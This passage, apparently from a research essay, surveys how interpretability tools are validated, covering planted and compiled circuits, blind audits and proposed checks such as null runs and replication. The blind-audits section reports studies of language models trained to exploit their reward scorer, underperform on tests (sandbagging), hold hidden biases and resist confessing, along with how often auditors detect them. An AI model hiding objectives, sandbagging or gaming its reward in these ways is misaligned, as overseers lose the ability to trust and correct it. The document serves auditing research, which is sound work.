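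For example, when the model that computes the fraction of x's so far receives "xacx", an MLP marks each x by writing 1, 0, 0, 1 to one entry of the residual stream. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to another entry. The stream's other 12 entries hold the input. The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates between attention layers and MLPs. A tool that identifies a head in the first layer as important is therefore wrong.

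Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own direction, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some of them less tidy by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced one step's value with its value on a different input, did the same to the matching part of the network, and penalised any difference between the network's output and the program's. Parts of the network with no assigned step could still contribute to the output, so they swapped the values of those parts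 too and penalised any change in the output.

InterpBench has 86 small models with planted circuits, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, performed best, though EAP-IG was statistically tied with it. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two.

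However, the planting may have influenced this result. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, and the models had very small ones, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect scores. The ranking may also not hold elsewhere, since exact patching did much worse than EAP-IG on the planted IOI circuit that Mueller and colleagues used.

To check how realistic the models were, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks and disabled everything it rejected. The planted networks' accuracy tracked the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' did. But when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the planted circuits affected the output, so the "known" answer may be only approximately right. Each model also performs a single task and has too few features for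 a useful test of SAEs, so Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations are a valuable complement.

### Blind audits

A blind audit works much like a secret injection at LIGO. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and another tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

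That audit had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI later prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three decoys.

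In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored both underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. This time the auditors got two of the five right, still slightly worse than guessing. Probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the decoys' habits also triggered them. With so few models and only one team, the audit can't give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that the earlier success came from an easier test.

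Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They trained one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into each of 56 models. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most effective tool, in which another model wrote many passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

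SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model directly into words, helped little overall. But SAEs did help in some cases. For one model that was hostile to AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and had received the stronger kind.

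### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

Weber's objection applies to all these tests, because a planted mechanism is a surrogate for one that a model learns in ordinary training. Some planted behaviours are far too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models that had planted behaviours with those of the original models. Even on the first few tokens of random, unrelated web text, the average difference revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this trace.

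In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same model showed its quirk about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied widely. One method worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a model might pick it up by accident. The resulting versions were usually among the hardest for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

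The oracles also did poorly on models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers, identifying it 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski's team found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk.

However, more realistic models are not always harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Its success correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a knowledge test. Planting a quirk had damaged some models so badly that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation.

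A common defence of simple test models is that failures on them are informative even if successes are not, because a tool that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. Gupta and colleagues make this argument, as does *Pando* (2026), a benchmark with planted decision rules. But the argument depends on the planted case being easier, and a tool might instead fail because the planting broke the model.

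Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that a short function returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict which such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions, although tools of these kinds had helped in audits of planted behaviours.

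Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept out of place in the conversation. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt, and the tools seldom show which part of the prompt caused the behaviour. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, so the tools might also have failed on planted quirks if the agent had been asked to predict an edit's effect.

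None of these experiments compares a planted behaviour with the same behaviour learned in ordinary training. To do so, researchers could start with OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and look for a habit that nobody intended. They would then repeat the relevant stage of training without the data they suspect of causing it. If the habit disappeared, they would know its source and have a clean model to work with. They could plant the habit in the clean model by several methods, matching how often the original showed it. Auditors would receive the original, planted and clean models without knowing which was which. For each tool, the gap would be

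success on planted models − success on original models

with the threshold set to give the same rate of false alarms on clean models. One habit would not be enough, because Szablewski and colleagues found that results varied with the quirk. If the gap had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points from habit to habit, testing 20 habits would determine its average to within about 13 points (1.96 × 30/√20).

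Removing data can show where a habit came from but not how the network computes it, so this experiment would calibrate audits but not searches for circuits. Researchers who search for circuits are in much the same position as the early makers of thermometers. They can use planted circuits to rule out bad tools, apply the remaining tools to an ordinary model, and check whether the resulting explanations predict the model's answers to new prompts. If a tool did well on planted circuits but its explanations predict those answers badly, the planted circuits were probably too unlike the learned ones, and researchers can try to build planted circuits that are more like them.

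## Safeguards for research that relies on shared tools

Researchers already have most of the checks they need against artifacts, but they tend to run them one at a time, and often only after someone has raised a doubt. It would make more sense to match the effort to the claim. Every study should pass a few quick software checks. A claim about a feature or circuit also needs null runs, a known-answer test and several analyses with different settings, and a claim that other people will build on needs to be repeated with different methods. This grading is a new proposal. Most of the safeguards against narrowing are also new, because there is little existing practice to draw on.

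### Checks for every study

The first check compares the library's version of the model with the original on a few dozen prompts. Some errors appear only when several texts are run as a batch or, for a model such as Gemma 2, when a text is longer than 4,096 tokens, so the prompts should include these cases. The test suites in TransformerLens and nnterp do part of this, but they can't cover the hooks in a researcher's own script. The researcher should therefore use a plain PyTorch hook to record an activation that the experiment depends on and compare it with what the library returns.

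Next, the researcher patches a run with its own activations, as Jacopin did, and confirms that the output stays the same. A hook that does nothing would also pass, so the researcher should replace the same activations with zeros and confirm that the output changes. A hook at the wrong point in the model can pass both tests. If the study uses an SAE or transcoder, the researcher can check for this mistake by measuring how well the SAE or transcoder reconstructs its target. Reconstruction should be better at the intended point than at the points on either side, and about as good as the developers reported.

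The remaining checks are to print the tokens of a few prompts and to record the exact version of the model and every library, along with the number format and loading options.

| Check | Failures it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs and activations with the original | Faulty copies, unexpected weight processing | Errors in the original code |
| Patch a run with itself, then with zeros | Leftover hooks, mixed-up texts in a batch, hooks that do nothing | A working hook at the wrong point |
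| Measure reconstruction at and around the reading point | An SAE or transcoder that receives the wrong activation | Mistakes between points with very similar activations |
| Print the tokens | A missing BOS token, shifted positions, an answer split into two tokens | Anything that goes wrong after tokenisation |
| Pin versions and settings | Results that change after an update | A bug in the pinned version |

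Writing a script for all this might take an afternoon, and running it takes minutes. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* is a good model for the record-keeping. Every number it reports traces back to a configuration, a random seed and a software environment. One script recomputes the main results from the raw data, and another compares the numbers in the manuscript with the stored results.

Each of these checks is already in use somewhere. The proposal adds that papers should publish the results as numbers, such as the largest difference in any token's log-probability, so that readers can judge whether the match was close enough.

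### Null runs and their price

Méloux and colleagues propose a reporting pipeline for claims about features and circuits. Researchers first state the behaviour they want to explain, the inputs they consider, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They then report the best explanation with its error, or all the best ones if several fit equally well. Finally, they give the uncertainty, compare the result with a null, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

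Méloux and colleagues want researchers to take these commitments literally but don't require the formal notation. The pipeline can't stop researchers from choosing a question that favours a particular explanation, but it makes the choice visible. Exploratory work is exempt, since it is meant to produce hypotheses. That is sensible as long as researchers test the resulting hypothesis on new data rather than just publishing their best exploratory result.

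The right null depends on what the researcher wants to rule out:

| Null | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the result come from picking the best of many latents? |
| Random layers with the original word vectors | Is the information already in the words? |
| One layer reset to random weights | Does the result depend on what that layer learned? |
| A partly trained version of the model | When in training did the structure appear? |
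| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on the tool's particular directions? |

A null is useful only if the method could do worse on it than on the real data. For example, a linear probe trained on rotated activations does as well as one trained on the originals, because it can learn a rotated version of the same weights. Rotation is therefore a reasonable null for a downloaded SAE whose weights stay fixed, but not for a probe or SAE trained on the rotated activations.

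According to Méloux and colleagues, null runs need not take much computation. Several of them take a single run of the model or less, and 20 random copies are enough to test one claim with a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who tests ten claims, and divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by ten to correct for multiple tests, needs a p-value of 0.005 for each claim and therefore at least 199 copies.

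Training takes more compute. If the original analysis involved training an SAE, the null run must too. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one A100, a type of graphics chip common in AI research, so SAEs for 20 random copies would take 240 hours. Their own protocol takes about 36 hours. The researcher trains three frozen versions of an SAE on the same data with the same settings, then scores them on every measure used as evidence that the full SAE learned something. Korznikov and colleagues recommend repeating this with several seeds and looking at the gap on each measure separately instead of combining them into a pass or fail. The protocol tests a dictionary as a whole, so a good result doesn't validate any particular latent.

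Developers who release a set of SAEs could spare other researchers most of this work by also releasing null baselines for at least one layer. These would include frozen versions of the SAEs and SAEs trained on copies of the model with random weights. Users could then download the baselines as easily as they now download the SAEs themselves. This is a new proposal, and it would make a release considerably more work.

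### An acceptance rule for circuits

Mahale's study also contains a rule for deciding whether a claim about a circuit is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists every setting that a competent person could defend, with a source for each, and publishes a program that turns any circuit into a claim. The analyst then runs all the combinations and calculates

π* = (number of analyses that give the most common claim) / (number of analyses that give any claim)

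The claim is acceptable at tolerance α if π* is at least 1 − α. The analyst also reports how many analyses produced no circuit. In Mahale's test on the IOI task, π* was 0.41, below the 0.80 required at the most lenient tolerance. A much vaguer claim, with only two possible versions, reached 0.73.

The rule is practical because the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. But the rule measures agreement, and different analyses can lead to the same meaningless claim. Mahale's large random circuits, for example, would score a perfect 1 because they all led to the same claim. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore also calculate π* for random circuits of the same sizes. An analyst could also raise the score by leaving out settings that would lower it.

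Mahale says the measurement takes little compute compared with the sweep that produced the circuits. But most researchers would not otherwise run a sweep, and this one took 1,320 circuit searches. A small group could instead sample 50 combinations at random. If the true share were 0.80, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/50), which is precise enough to tell 0.80 from 0.41 but not from 0.75.

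### "This latent detects sentiment"

In a hypothetical example, a researcher uses these checks together to test whether one of the roughly 16,000 latents in an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B detects sentiment. The researcher writes down in advance that the claim fails if the latent does no better than latents from random networks, or if it is often wrong about texts whose sentiment is obvious to people.

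The software checks immediately show that the SAE explains 52 per cent of the variance in the activations, while its developers reported 80 per cent. The hook is one layer too early because the researcher counted layers from one and the library counts from zero. Moving the hook to the correct layer raises the figure to 80 per cent.

The researcher then uses 200 film reviews, half of them favourable, to find the latent whose activity best separates the two kinds. The best one is right about 176 reviews, or 88 per cent. Some of this success could be luck, since the researcher picked the best of 16,000. If the labels were random, and each latent were active on half the reviews independently of the others, a latent's accuracy would have a standard deviation of

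√(0.25/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

By chance alone, the best of 16,000 latents would typically score about 64 per cent, or about four standard deviations above 50 per cent. A run with shuffled labels gives a similar figure. The latent also correctly classifies 840 of 1,000 new reviews, so its accuracy is not due to luck.

For the next null, the researcher replaces the layers in 20 copies of Gemma with random ones but keeps the word vectors, trains an SAE on each copy, and repeats the whole search. The search has to be repeated because it would be unfair to compare the real model's best latent with an average latent from a random model. On the 1,000 new reviews, the best latents from the random copies are right 73 per cent of the time on average and 79 per cent at most. The p-value is 1/21, so the claim passes. But the real model's latent beats the average random copy by only 11 points,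 compared with 34 points over guessing.

The known-answer test gives a worse result. The researcher uses Tracr to build a small network that only calculates the share of a review's words that appear on a list of 100 words of praise. On the same 1,000 reviews, this network is right 78 per cent of the time. Using the procedure, the researcher would therefore have concluded that the network detects sentiment, even though it only counts words.

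So the researcher writes 200 sentences in which the individual words conflict with the overall judgement, such as "I wanted to love this brilliant cast and couldn't." The latent classifies only 62 of them correctly (31 per cent), while Gemma classifies 176 correctly when asked. The original claim fails because the model can recognise sentiment in these sentences but the latent does not track it.

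The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the latent is active on words of praise. This also explains why it did better than the latents from the random networks, if those mostly respond to single words while this one responds to dozens. To test whether Gemma uses the latent, the researcher removes it while the model completes "Overall, the film was". The logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" falls by 0.8 on average. Removing random directions of the same size lowers this difference by at most 0.1.

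Lastly, the researcher repeats the analysis with four SAEs, three ways of deciding whether a latent is active on a review, and two sources of reviews. The analysis leads to the claim about words of praise in 20 of these 24 combinations, and to a latent for numerical ratings in the other four. By Mahale's rule, π* is 20/24, or 0.83, which is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.20 but not at 0.10. The researcher should report the four exceptions when publishing the claim.

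### Repeating a headline claim

Some claims deserve a stronger check than this, such as a claim that a company cites as evidence that its model is safe. For these claims, a second group should list everything the original result depended on and replace as much of it as possible, including the method.

To repeat the result about words of praise, the second group could use NNsight and product reviews. It could replace the SAE with a direction computed as the average activation on words of praise minus the average on neutral words. If subtracting this direction from the activations also makes "great" less likely, the result doesn't depend on the SAE. Both methods still assume that the model represents praise as a direction. The group could avoid that assumption by changing only the input, adding words of praise to unfavourable reviews without changing the verdict. If "great" did not become more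 likely, the claim would be in doubt. An increase would be weaker evidence for the claim, because many mechanisms could cause it.

Such a repetition can take weeks or months, and researchers have had little reason to spend that time on somebody else's finding. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, tried to change this with a special track and a Reproducibility Challenge. The track accepts papers of up to six pages that reproduce established results. In its *Call for Papers*, the workshop asks in particular for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. The challenge invited participants to strengthen a paper's baselines, test which parts of a method matter, or try the method with other models and tools, including NNsight. Both welcomed work that papers with more novel results tend to crowd out, and the challenge explicitly encouraged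 negative results.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers both confirmations and failures, but only of claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. This excludes the original work on the IOI circuit and anything that appeared only as a blog post. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must also accept a paper before the track will consider it. The BlackboxNLP workshop is scheduled for late October and NeurIPS opens on 6 December, so it is too early to say how many interpretability findings will survive this scrutiny.

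### Reviews that never close

Many useful checks are too small for even a six-page paper. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a comment on the forum LessWrong, whose writer had retested the IOI circuit by another method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Such comments are easy to miss, and posts on chat servers and social media can disappear.

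They presented their remedy, continuous collaborative reviewing, at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and objections to individual plots on a shared platform at any time after a paper appears, and use this material to write and keep revising guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depended on it. These warnings would be particularly useful for shared tools, since a fault in one SAE collection could affect hundreds of papers.

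A fictional audit illustrates the guidelines. A study claims to have found the components a medical model uses to recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors check the prompts and reproduce the main plots without finding a problem. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's conclusion.

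A word's probability and its logit difference from an alternative can move in opposite directions. Suppose that "urgent", "non-urgent" and an irrelevant word have logits of 1, 0 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is about 0.24. If a patch changes the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, that probability rises to about 0.51, but only because the irrelevant word has become less likely. The logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" has halved, from 1 to 0.5.

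Lan and colleagues have not yet tested the platform with users, and its value depends on researchers using it. They hope people will want a public record of their reviews, much as programmers want a record of their code. They also suggest that AI agents could trace long chains of claims and estimate how likely each is to be true, with people checking the output. The record of which claims depend on which others seems more valuable than the estimates, because the estimates would look more precise than the judgements behind them.

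### Keeping other questions open

None of these measures does much about narrowing, and a reproducibility track may even reinforce it.

Researchers can write down their question, and what would count as a negative answer, before they choose a tool. Pre-registration is an established practice that both Mahale and Jacopin used, but doing it before choosing a tool is new. In the invented example, the researcher began by asking which latent detects sentiment and ended with a sound result about words of praise. Someone who began by asking how Gemma determines a review's sentiment would notice that the question is still open, because Gemma correctly interpreted most of the sentences that the latent got wrong. Writing the question down takes an hour at most, but it won't help if a researcher's training has already limited the questions that come to mind.

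Papers could also include a line about what the researchers wanted to ask but couldn't. For example, they might have wanted to follow a judgement through a long conversation but had only a tool that explains one token at a time. A workshop could collect these lines into a public list for tool developers and funders. The requests that accumulated at TransformerLens formed a similar list, but of new models rather than research questions. The list would take little work, though somebody would have to maintain it, and it would include only questions that people have thought of.

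A list changes little unless someone funds the work. Funders and conferences could reserve perhaps a tenth of their money and places for projects whose main result doesn't depend on the most widely used libraries or dictionaries. Reviewers would judge these projects by how well they answer their question, and would not ask for a comparison with SAEs. At a workshop with 100 places, this would displace about ten of the lowest-ranked papers, the ones on which reviewers' preferences are probably least reliable. Some of the replacements would be weak, and some applicants would relabel ordinary projects to qualify, as may have happened with oncogenes. The funders should decide in advance when to end the scheme if nobody outside it takes up the new questions.

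### Cost, rote answers and early standards

Small groups may not be able to afford all of these safeguards. The software checks and shuffled labels cost almost nothing, but the 240 hours of computing for 20 SAEs would cost $480 at an assumed $2 an hour, which is trivial for a company but a lot for a student. Matching the checks to the size of the claim helps, and downloadable nulls would too. A student who can't afford a null run can still publish the finding as a hypothesis.

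Better evidence supports the worry that researchers will fill in any checklist by rote. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading language-technology conference. The checklist has 23 questions about matters such as data, experiments and risks, and researchers who answer "no" to certain questions have to explain why. In the main track, about 45 per cent of these explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. In 15.5 per cent of papers, the answers contradicted each other (Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives 6 per cent). For example, researchers denied having used or created any data or code, then said they had documented it.

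Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word counts are a crude measure, because a short explanation can be adequate. Their proposed minimum length would probably make explanations longer without improving them. A more promising suggestion is to disable follow-up questions that no longer apply, which makes the contradictions impossible. They also cite an earlier study in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, so researchers may have an incentive to answer "yes".

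These safeguards should therefore require researchers to report a number and the script that produced it. Researchers can easily answer "yes" to "Did you compare the model with the original?" without checking, whereas answering "What was the largest difference?" requires somebody to run the comparison. Researchers could still invent a figure, but anyone with the script could detect this by running it.

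Another objection is that a young field should not fix its standards yet. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would bring disagreements into the open, and that guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise. However, their own fictional audit rejects one measure in favour of the logit difference, which Wu and colleagues had criticised because it can halve without changing the model's answer. Requiring everyone to use the logit difference would replace one debatable convention with another. It would be safer to require researchers to report both measures and explain any conflict.

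Finally, the safeguards could themselves become a shared tool with faults. Suppose everyone used the same script for null runs, and it compared the best latent in the real model with a randomly chosen latent in each random copy. Nearly every proposed feature would pass, and hundreds of papers would report passing the check. Publishing a short description of each check along with its code would let some groups write their own version. Those groups should also generate their own random copies.

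The safeguards need known-answer tests too. An organiser could take sound analyses, plant faults such as a misplaced hook in some of them, and ask researchers to find the faulty ones using only the standard checks. Ten planted faults would be too few, because even if researchers found them all, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A larger test would give a more precise estimate, but only for the kinds of fault the organiser planted.
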